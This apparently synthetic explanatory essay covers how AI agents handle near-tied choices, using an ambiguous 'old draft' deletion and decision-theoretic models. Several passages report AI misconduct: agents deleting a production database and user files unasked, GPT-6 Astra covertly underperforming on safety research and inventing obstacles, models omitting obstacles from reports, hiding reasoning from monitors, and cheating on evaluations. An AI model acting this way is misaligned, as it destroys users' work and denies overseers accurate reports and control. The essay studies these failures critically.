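# Designing AI agents that express calibrated hesitation between nearly indistinguishable options

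## Near-ties and three ways to respond to them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, booking travel or running code. Some of the choices it faces are near-ties, meaning that its evidence barely favours one option over the other. Designers have to decide what the agent should do in a near-tie and how much of its doubt it should show the user. This problem draws on machine learning, decision theory and the study of how people work with machines.

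A manager tells an office agent to delete "the old draft" of a proposal, but the folder holds two drafts. One is named "Proposal draft (old)" but was edited on 12 May. The other is named "Proposal draft" and was last edited on 3 April. The manager could mean the first file because of its name or the second because of its date. Reading the drafts does not show which one to delete, because each has paragraphs that the other lacks. The manager is still working from one of them, and the shared drive keeps no copies of deleted files.

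The same agent also has to book a hotel room for the manager's next trip, and it finds two that meet every requirement. They are in the same hotel and have the same price, bed type and cancellation terms. One is on the third floor and the other is on the fourth, and the manager would be equally happy in either.

Both choices are near-ties, but picking the wrong draft destroys work that exists nowhere else, while either room is fine.

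### Value gap, confidence and margin

The value gap is how much better one option is than the other for the person the agent serves. It is large for the drafts and about zero for the rooms. It depends on the manager's situation, not on what the agent believes. Confidence is the probability the agent assigns to an option being the right one, and it changes as the agent learns more. If the manager mentioned which draft was still in use, the agent's confidence would rise to nearly 100%, but the value gap between the drafts would not change.

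An agent can estimate the size of a value gap without being able to tell which option is better. It may work out that deleting the wrong draft would be a serious loss, but not which draft is the wrong one. With the rooms, there is hardly a right option at all, and an agent required to assign probabilities would probably split them 50–50. It might give the same split for the drafts, so an even split alone doesn't show whether the choice matters.

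The margin is the difference between the agent's confidence in its first choice and its confidence in its second. If the agent gives 55% to the file with "old" in its name and 45% to the other, the margin is 10 points. With only two options, the margin can be calculated from the top confidence alone, but with more options it can't. An agent that gives 40% to one file and 6% to each of ten others has low confidence in its first choice but a wide margin of 34 points. An agent that gives 48%, 47% and 5% to three files is more confident in its first choice, but it faces a near-tie because its margin is only one point.

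*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) prompts the model behind a robot to score each possible behaviour by how well its outcome fits the user's instruction. If several behaviours seem equally likely, the model is told to spread the scores evenly, which leaves a margin of zero between them. A separate prompt has the model write a question that presents the available options to the user.

### Calibration

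A margin is only as reliable as the confidence figures it is based on. An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that choices made at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

Suppose two agents work through the same 100 choices between pairs of files, and each picks the right file 60 times. The first agent reports 60% confidence every time and is calibrated. The second reports 90% every time and is overconfident by 30 points. The margin between the two options is 20 points for the first agent (60 minus 40) and 80 for the second (90 minus 10). If the designer requires the agents to check with the user whenever their margin falls below 30 points, the first agent checks every time and the second never does, even though both face the same near-ties.

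Gaps this large or larger occur in real agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 demanding software tasks. Each model produced a fix, and then a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it worked. The average estimates were far too high for all three models. GPT-5.2 Codex gave 73% when 35% of its fixes worked, Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% worked. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all the methods of asking they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed fixes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful fixes were under 30%.

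Lowering the estimates is not enough to fix this. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success partway through tasks, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The drop was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a person watching the agent's doubt grow would have learned almost nothing about which tasks to worry about.

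*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) requires an agent's confidence at each step to match the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything the agent has seen so far. It uses this definition because a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be correct at any one step. Confidence should therefore be close to 100% in the booking example, where either room will do, but close to 50% in the deletion example, where only one file is right. The margin instead uses confidence in one option over another, which does not separate the two cases this way. An agent that reports a single number has to make clear which of the two probabilities it means.

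### The silent pick, the silent stall and expressed hesitation

In a silent pick, the agent chooses one option in a near-tie without saying that the choice was close. For example, it deletes one of the drafts and reports that it has deleted the old one. If it guessed wrong, nothing in the report gives the manager a reason to check.

*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents ambiguous instructions, calls this "silent failure". The agent ignores the ambiguity and writes code based on the most likely assumption, for example that "clean up" the data means dropping every row with a missing value. This was the most common failure when the agent had only a single turn. Agents that operate a computer through its ordinary programs do something similar. In one test from *Just Do It!?* (2025), the instruction to share some notes did not specify the level of access but indicated that the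 user did not know the recipient well. GPT-4.1 shared them under the default setting, "Full Access". This is arguably worse than a silent choice in a near-tie, because the little evidence available favored more limited access.

The best-known accident of this sort happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent did not ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually recovered its data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the agent as saying that it had "guessed" the deletion would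 affect only a test environment and "didn't verify". It is hard to say whether this was a near-tie, because a model's later account of itself is weak evidence of how confident it was at the time. The agent may have had no doubt when it ran the command.

An incident from August 2026 looks more like the two drafts, although it rests on a single Reddit user's account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced temporary backup, deleted it, and replied, "Sorry, typo."

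The opposite failure is a silent stall, in which the agent delays, loops or stops in a near-tie without saying why. It might open both drafts, compare the dates, reread the instruction, and repeat these steps until it reaches its step limit. Or it might finish the rest of the clean-up and send a report that leaves out the drafts. No work is lost, but the manager may assume that the old draft is gone. On finding both files, the manager can't tell whether the agent was unsure or crashed.

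*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rightly does not score such a stall as caution. The benchmark tests whether agents hold back when they should, and an agent passes such a test only if it ends with an explicit refusal or a question. An agent fails if it halts silently partway through, or if it takes the critical action while voicing doubts about it. The paper describes travel agents that cancelled a flight, found no suitable seat on a later one, and only then told the user about the problem. In the office, the equivalent would be an agent that deletes one of the drafts and only then mentions that there were two.

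An agent expresses hesitation when it signals to a person or another agent that it is unsure, which options it is unsure between, and why. Before it deletes anything, the office agent might write: "Two files could be the old draft. 'Proposal draft (old)' has the matching name, but someone edited it on 12 May. 'Proposal draft' has not changed since 3 April. Which one should I delete?"

The message is much less useful if any part of that is missing. *ClarEval* lists generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" as a distinct failure, because the user cannot tell which details are missing. If the message named both files but gave no reason, the manager would have to open them and redo the comparison. Given the reason, most managers could answer in a few words.

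The office agent's message is also a clarifying question, which means a question to someone whose answer could change what the agent does. An agent can also express hesitation without asking a question. After booking the third-floor room, it could mention that an equivalent one was free on the fourth. Stopping to ask which floor the manager wanted would be over-asking, which means asking when a justified action was available. Deleting a draft on a 55% guess is under-asking, which means acting when a question was needed.

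### Buridan's ass and Fredkin's paradox

A famous philosophical example of a silent stall is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical piles of hay, has no reason to prefer either, and starves. The donkey is named after John Buridan, who taught philosophy in fourteenth-century Paris, but it appears nowhere in his writings. The puzzle is much older than Buridan. Aristotle mentioned a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty and stays stuck between food and drink. The Persian philosopher Al-Ghazali imagined a man in front of two equally good dates and thought it obvious that the man would just take one.

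Jack Zupko, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* (2002), suggests that the donkey began as a parody. Buridan held that when the goodness of an option is uncertain, the will can defer the choice for more thought. Later critics found it absurd that freedom should consist in doing nothing. But on Zupko's reading, Buridan held that the will can defer only if the intellect judges that it would be good to consider the matter further, a condition the parody leaves out. Deferring is then another option to weigh against the rest. That is a reasonable policy for the two drafts, where there is something left to find out, but further thought seems unlikely to add anything about two identical piles of hay.

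Nobody expects a real donkey to starve this way, although Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* shows that no decision-maker can guarantee to settle every such case within a fixed time. The everyday problem is wasted effort. In *Fashion and Style*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this problem as Fredkin's paradox, after the physicist Edward Fredkin. The more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters correspondingly less. Someone who thinks for as long as a choice feels hard will therefore spend the most time on the choices that matter least. Minsky's advice was to settle arbitrary choices the way one did before, and to stop reasoning once "fairly sure that further thought will just waste time".

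This is right for the hotel rooms. An agent that spends ten minutes comparing the third floor with the fourth wastes that time and could just as well toss a coin. Shao (2025) observes in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that even people who otherwise dismiss random choice as irrational tend to accept it when the options are symmetrical.

For the drafts it is wrong, and a little algebra shows where it breaks down. Let p be the agent's confidence in its first choice and G the value gap. The first choice is better than the second by G with probability p, and worse by G with probability 1 − p. Its expected advantage is therefore

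pG − (1 − p)G = (2p − 1)G,

which is the margin multiplied by the value gap. The result is small in both examples, and this is the sense in which the options in each pair seem equally attractive. For the rooms it is small because G is about zero. For the drafts G is large, and the result is small only because the agent cannot tell which file is which.

If the agent picks the first choice, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and then loses G compared with knowing the right answer, so its expected loss is (1 − p)G. That is still about zero for the rooms, but it is nearly half of a large value gap for the drafts, where p is only just above one half. The agent can therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters if the options seem equal because they are equal, but not if they seem equal because it knows too little.

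If an agent must act at once and can learn nothing more, a defender of the paradox could rightly say that it makes no real difference which draft the agent deletes, since the expected result is nearly the same either way. Such an agent would also gain nothing by agonising over the drafts. But the office agent can ask the manager, so it has to consider the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before choosing. For a reliable answer from the manager, that value is the full (1 − p)G, to be weighed against the disruption of interrupting them.

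All of this assumes that the agent has estimated the value gap roughly correctly, and it may not have. If the manager uses a wheelchair and only the fourth-floor room has a step-free shower, the rooms are not equivalent, and a coin toss has an even chance of giving the manager a shower they cannot use. If the two drafts had been identical, the agent could have deleted either one without mentioning it.

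## Why an agent should show its doubt, and what speaks against it

The plainest reason for an agent to show its doubt is that the manager can settle in a few words what the agent cannot work out from the folder. A silent pick also misleads the manager about the evidence and leaves nobody able to correct the agent's doubt. But questions take up people's time, and people often answer them without thinking.

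### The person may know what the agent does not

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the first argument. The model describes when a robot would let a person switch it off, but the calculation also fits an agent deciding whether to check before it acts.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot does not know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for her to allow it or switch it off. The person cannot write down everything she wants, but in the simplest version of the game she can always tell whether the proposed action is good for her.

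A robot that decides alone should act if the expected value of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise. This gives it max(E[U], 0), where E is the probability-weighted average over all possibilities. If the robot waits, only the good actions go ahead, which gives E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose U is +10 or −10 at even odds. Acting alone gives an average of 0, no better than switching off. Deferring gives 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than deciding alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

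The two drafts fit the same model if U is the advantage of deleting the agent's first choice rather than its second. If the agent has confidence p in its first choice and the value gap is G, deferring gains (1 − p)G, the same value calculated earlier for a reliable answer from the manager.

The advantage shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring in the ±10 example yields 5 − 10e, which is 4 if she errs 10% of the time, 2 if she errs 30% of the time, and 0 if she answers at random. For the drafts, the gain becomes (1 − p − e)G. Since 1 − p is the agent's own error rate, asking helps only if the manager is wrong less often than the agent would be. A fallible manager therefore helps most when the options are nearly tied. One who errs 10% of the time would greatly help an agent with 55% confidence but make matters slightly worse for one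 with 95%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a similar result from a more realistic model, in which the person errs less when more is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. When acting and not acting look equally good, μ is zero, and so is the second term. The robot then does better to wait as long as the person's decisions track the value of the action at all. When the robot is sure of its task and the person is unreliable, the second term dominates. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)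 likewise finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

More doubt is not always safer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use.

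The game also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting and any source of information besides the person, both of which matter for the drafts. A real agent should look in the folder before it bothers the manager. The robot in the game also only announces a plan, without mentioning any doubt. A manager who reads "I am about to delete 'Proposal draft (old)'" may well approve, not knowing that a second file exists. Telling her about both files makes a wrong answer less likely, so the benefit of deferring depends partly on how much doubt the agent shows.

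### A silent pick misstates the evidence

If the agent reports that it has deleted the old draft, the manager will assume that there was only one candidate. In research with the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI defined "covert actions" as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. The second file is relevant, so an agent that noticed it and said nothing would meet this definition. An agent that never noticed it would have made an ordinary mistake, though the manager would still be misled.

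Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains a safety feature in the company's coding agent, describes a case from real use. A user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Anthropic does not say how similar the next-closest name was, so this may not have been a near-tie. But the user had no way of knowing that the agent was matching names.

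Some recent models have become worse at reporting what they did and what obstacles they met. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model's successors were released, but in OpenAI's own tests they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

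Honesty alone does not require the agent to stop and ask. A line in the final report would also be honest about the drafts, but it would come too late to save the file. Honesty also does not require the agent to mention every close call. A long task may contain hundreds of them, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. If the report leaves out the room on the fourth floor, it does not mislead the manager about anything they care about. The argument from honesty gets stronger as the value gap grows.

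### Nobody can correct a doubt that stays hidden

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November 2026, concerns its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project, on testing models for sabotage, stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

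OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable, with only the names, comments and documentation changed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that Astra completed 10% of the graded items under the safety label and 16% under the capabilities label. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs with open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also removed runs in which the model decided in its written reasoning to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

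The pattern suggests that the doubts affected the work even when the model wrote down no decision to act on them, although a correlation cannot prove it. In one case, a researcher was training a model to evade monitoring. Astra saw how to fix some code, judged that the fix might help the experiment, and withheld it without telling the researcher.

Astra doubted whether it should help at all, and nothing shows that it found the options evenly balanced, so its case differs from the near-tie between the two drafts. It also did worse work, whereas an agent that silently picks a draft is at least trying to do what the manager asked. But in both cases, a person could have resolved the doubt if they had known about it. A researcher could have explained why the experiment was legitimate or given the task to someone else. Instead, the researchers risked concluding that a method did not work when the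 model had not tried it properly.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, attributes the underperformance to the model finding the tasks "sketchy" but not wanting to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it did find that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. A designer who wants an agent to voice its doubts should probably ask it to do so explicitly, because a general instruction to be cautious may only make it do less.

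Hidden doubts may become harder to find by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been testing how well this kind of monitoring works. In their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected (summarised in AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

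One such property is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Comparing two file names with two dates takes a person seconds, so a model could easily do it without writing anything down. Recent models are also better at keeping a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

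Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can omit what decided its answer. In a 2025 experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages may overstate the problem, because the models are now old and later work found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

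Asking the model afterwards is not much better. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and caught all five breaking the rules of their tasks. When asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

An agent's written reasoning is a useful supplement to an explicit message telling the user about its doubt, but a poor substitute for one. Both come from the same model and can leave out the same things, but designers can require the message in a fixed form at a fixed moment, then check it against what the agent did and how things turned out.

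### Interruptions cost time

Every question interrupts someone, and the agent may sit idle until the answer comes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that across 500,000 sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

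In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 21% were to collect test results or other diagnostics, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain passwords or access, and 11% to get approval for an action. The first group probably contains most of the near-ties, but it must also include choices where one approach was clearly better. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking needless questions or stopping at the wrong moments. The data end in early 2026 and cover one product.

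Some evidence suggests that people get more done when an agent interrupts them less. Claude Code later introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions so that the user need not approve each one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Some of that gain may have other causes, because teams that choose auto mode may differ from those that do not.

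These are good reasons to ask less, but they don't justify hiding doubt. Most of the interruptions that auto mode removed were permission requests, which the old default required however sure the agent was. An agent can also show doubt without stopping, by acting and then mentioning the alternative. This is often enough, because few actions are irreversible. In the autonomy study, Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents on Anthropic's platform to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that it could not undo. Stopping is worth considering if one of those four also involves a near-tie with a large value gap. Whether the agent should stop then depends on how much the question would burden the user, which a designer can estimate and weigh against the value of the answer.

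### People approve without reading

Asking users for confirmation doesn't protect them if they click "yes" without looking. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests in one count and 97% in a later one, published in August 2026. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too.

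Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than users working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the drop over the session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

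In the off-switch game, the value of deferring to a person depends heavily on how often she stops bad actions. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and she approves every good action. Deferring to her is worth 5 if she stops every bad action, but only 5 − (0.5 × 0.864 × 10), or about 0.7, if she stops 13.6% of them. If she stops only 5%, it is worth 0.25. Even a small penalty for asking could cancel a benefit of that size.

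Users may respond differently when an agent voices a specific doubt. A permission request looks much the same whether the agent is certain or guessing, so users have no reason to read it more closely than the last fifty. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which give them more to decide, but 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that people read rare and substantial questions, and it gives designers a strong reason to keep such questions rare.

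Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that the other 11% would still have got through.

Automatic checks are also particularly weak when instructions are ambiguous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, the checking model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A checker could detect that deleting a draft is risky, but only the manager can say which draft they meant.

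### Doubt can shift the blame, excuse idleness or steer the answer

An agent that asks before every risky step leaves its user answerable for the results, because the user approved each step. Anthropic acknowledges that permission requests require developers to make dozens or even hundreds of important security decisions a day.

This complaint is fair when the person has no better basis for the decision than the agent. A manager who cannot read code, asked which of two database commands is safer, is in much the same position as the toddler in the car. The complaint is less convincing for the drafts, because the manager knows which one is still in use and the agent's message gives the evidence on both sides. If the agent kept its doubt to itself and chose wrongly, the manager would still lose the work.

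An agent can also use doubt as an excuse to avoid work, much as Astra invented obstacles. While looking for the cause, OpenAI found that one set of training examples made a model markedly more likely to invent missing permissions and to stop work citing safety. Such excuses look like prudence. The remedy is to check the agent's stated doubts against outcomes. If an agent keeps reporting a 55–45 split but people choose its first option 95% of the time, it is exaggerating its doubt.

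Steering is harder to detect. The agent decides which options to mention, in what order and in what words, and it could make one draft sound obsolete or leave out another. Because of this risk, Anthropic hides everything Claude writes from the model that checks its actions, so that Claude cannot argue its way past the check. A test reported by Exame gives this choice some support. When GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has established why, and a human reader might react differently.

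The best protection is for the agent to give reasons that the user can verify, such as file names and dates, and to keep them separate from any recommendation. This will not stop an agent from leaving an option out. But requiring the agent to pick silently would not limit its influence, because it would then make the whole decision for the user.

### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers favour disclosure, at least in what they say. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Auto mode applies a stricter rule to risky actions, treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

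The Decoder reports that OpenAI has experimented with training models on a written specification whose principles include "no covert actions" and "proactive transparency". OpenAI similarly said in response to the Astra findings that a model may decline part of a task on safety grounds but should tell the user what it is leaving undone.

These rules give little guidance on how close two options must be before the agent should express doubt, and they compete with pressure to finish the job. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking for permission it needed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work past obstacles.

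## Finding out why two options look alike

A near-tie has at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different next step, so an agent has to work out the cause before it can respond sensibly.

| Why the options look alike | In the office | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally good | Two identical hotel rooms on different floors | Pick one |
| A fact about the world is missing | The manager wants the hotel nearer the client, and the agent has not looked up the client's address | Look it up |
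| The person's intention or preference is missing | "The old draft" could refer to the name or the date | Ask |
| Each is better in a way that does not trade off against the other | For a team away day, a quiet country house or a hotel beside the station | Present the trade-off |
| None meets the requirements | Every hotel within a ten-minute walk is over budget | Propose a change |

An agent cannot tell from the margin why two options look alike, because it might report an even split in all five cases. To find the cause, it should first check whether any option meets the requirements, and then whether one action would be acceptable whatever the missing information turned out to be. If there is no such action, it should search the files and records it can read, and ask the person only about what it cannot find there. If the person has not settled a trade-off themselves, that will usually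 become clear last, when they try to answer.

### The shared-action test

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for whether missing information matters. Let P be what the agent knows about people's preferences, and Comp(P) the set of complete rankings consistent with it. Let F be the set of objectives the agent might be meant to pursue, and C the hard constraints. For a complete ranking p and an objective f, Γ(p, f, C) is the set of acceptable actions.

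If the agent knows the objective, f\*, but not all the preferences, the actions that are acceptable in every case are

R_pref = ⋂ Γ(p, f\*, C), taken over all p in Comp(P).

If it knows the preferences, p\*, but not the objective, they are

R_obj = ⋂ Γ(p\*, f, C), taken over all f in F.

If this set is not empty, the agent should take any action in it. If the set is empty but each case has an acceptable action, the agent should ask. If the agent knows both the preferences and the objective and Γ(p\*, f\*, C) is empty, no answer about preferences can help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints and an action that the change makes possible.

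In one of the paper's examples, four residents choose an apartment together. The table shows how each resident ranks the apartments, with 1 as the best.

| Apartment | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Worst rank | Sum of ranks | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9,500 | 36 min |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 39 min |
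| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 10,000 | 18 min |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7,000 | 52 min |

Suppose the residents want to keep the least satisfied of them as happy as possible. This means choosing the apartment whose worst rank is best, which is Apartment 1. Now suppose the agent does not know whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Swapping them moves Apartment 1 up to second place for Resident 1, but its worst rank is still 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it without asking.

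If the agent instead does not know whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, the answer determines which apartment it should choose. Swapping the two in Resident 1's ranking gives Apartment 1 a worst rank of 4 and Apartment 2 a worst rank of 3, so Apartment 2 wins. No action is acceptable under both rankings, so the agent should ask Resident 1 to compare the two apartments. In both versions, the agent lacks exactly one comparison from Resident 1.

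The same reasoning applies when the rankings are complete but the objective is unclear. Apartment 4 has the lowest sum of ranks and the most first places, so an agent unsure which of those two objectives to use can choose it. If the residents might instead care most about the worst rank, Apartment 1 becomes a candidate. The agent then has to ask which objective to use, even though two of the three favour Apartment 4, because nobody has told it to decide by majority.

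Finally, suppose the residents will pay at most 7,000 and commute for at most 18 minutes. No apartment qualifies. Raising the rent limit to 10,000 would allow Apartment 3, and raising the commute limit to 52 minutes would allow Apartment 4. The benchmark accepts either proposal because it does not define how much rent a shorter commute is worth. A real agent probably does not have that information either, so it should offer both proposals.

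The test gives the right answers in the office examples. "The old draft" could mean either of two files, so the agent should ask which one to delete. Both hotel rooms fit any reading of the request, so the agent should book one.

The test ignores probability. A reading with a 1% chance of being right can rule out an action as easily as one with a 50% chance, so designers have to decide when a reading is too unlikely to count. The test also ignores how bad a mistake would be. Moving both drafts to an archive folder fails because it is not quite what the manager asked for on either reading, but it might be a good compromise. Li and colleagues distinguish their test from methods that minimise the worst possible regret, which can accept such compromises. They vary only one source of doubt at a time and give no order of priority for an agent that is unsure about both the preferences and the constraints.

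Exact solvers list every case in the benchmark, but a working agent has to think of the readings itself. If it never considers the dates, it will see only one old draft. Writing the cases down seems to help, since all three models tested this way made better decisions when the prompt required evidence such as the best action in each case.

Without such prompting, models often invent a rule to reach an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models sets of rankings and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the rankings. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable questions, and close to zero in several settings. The models did best on these when an item was visibly missing from a list, and worst when nothing looked missing and they had to work out that no answer followed.

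Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even for some questions that could be answered from the rankings. Similarly, when Hosseini and colleagues let models report that a problem had no solution, the models caught more impossible problems but also wrongly declared solvable ones impossible. An agent that says no option fits should therefore have to name the requirement each option fails. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

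### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent's confidence may be low because the request is vague or because the task is hard. A shopping agent may be unsure because the user never mentioned a colour, or because forty shirts match the description and it has not yet found the best one. In the first case it should ask the user about the colour, and in the second it should keep searching.

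Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two with a prompt. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its doubt about the request. A rating of 0 means only one solution fits, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user. After choosing, it rates its confidence that the action will advance the task. It explains both ratings in writing. The prompt also instructs the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, which is how it can distinguish the hotel rooms from the drafts.

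Matsnev tested the prompt with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, using 100 tasks in each. Half of the requests lacked something important, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about one of these requests, it received the full version and carried on. For comparison, Matsnev ran the same models with two prompts that asked for a single confidence figure, one of which kept earlier figures in the agent's memory.

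Separating the two doubts helped, but the results were still poor. On the household tasks, an average of 68% of the agents' decisions about whether to ask were right, compared with 58% and 63% for the single-figure prompts. On the shopping tasks, 49% were right, compared with 32% and 29%. An agent that asked every time would have scored 50% on both. The models also varied widely. GLM-4.7 answered 83% of the incomplete shopping requests with a question, while GPT-5.1 did so for only 10%.

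Scores as low as 29% mean that the agents often asked about complete requests and stayed silent about incomplete ones. This may be because a complete request lists more features, so the shop is less likely to stock a product that has them all. The agents may have asked because nothing matched, mistaking an impossible request for a vague one.

The extra questions in the prompt may also distract the agent. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with the single-figure prompt and 27.0% with the prompt that asked for two separate ratings. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, that gap could be chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32% to 19% on a set of realistic website tasks is less likely to be chance, though it comes from only 100 tasks. Matsnev found that when the two-rating agent failed a task at which the single-figure agent succeeded, it had often spent much of its reasoning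 debating whether the request was complete.

### Asking the user or checking the world

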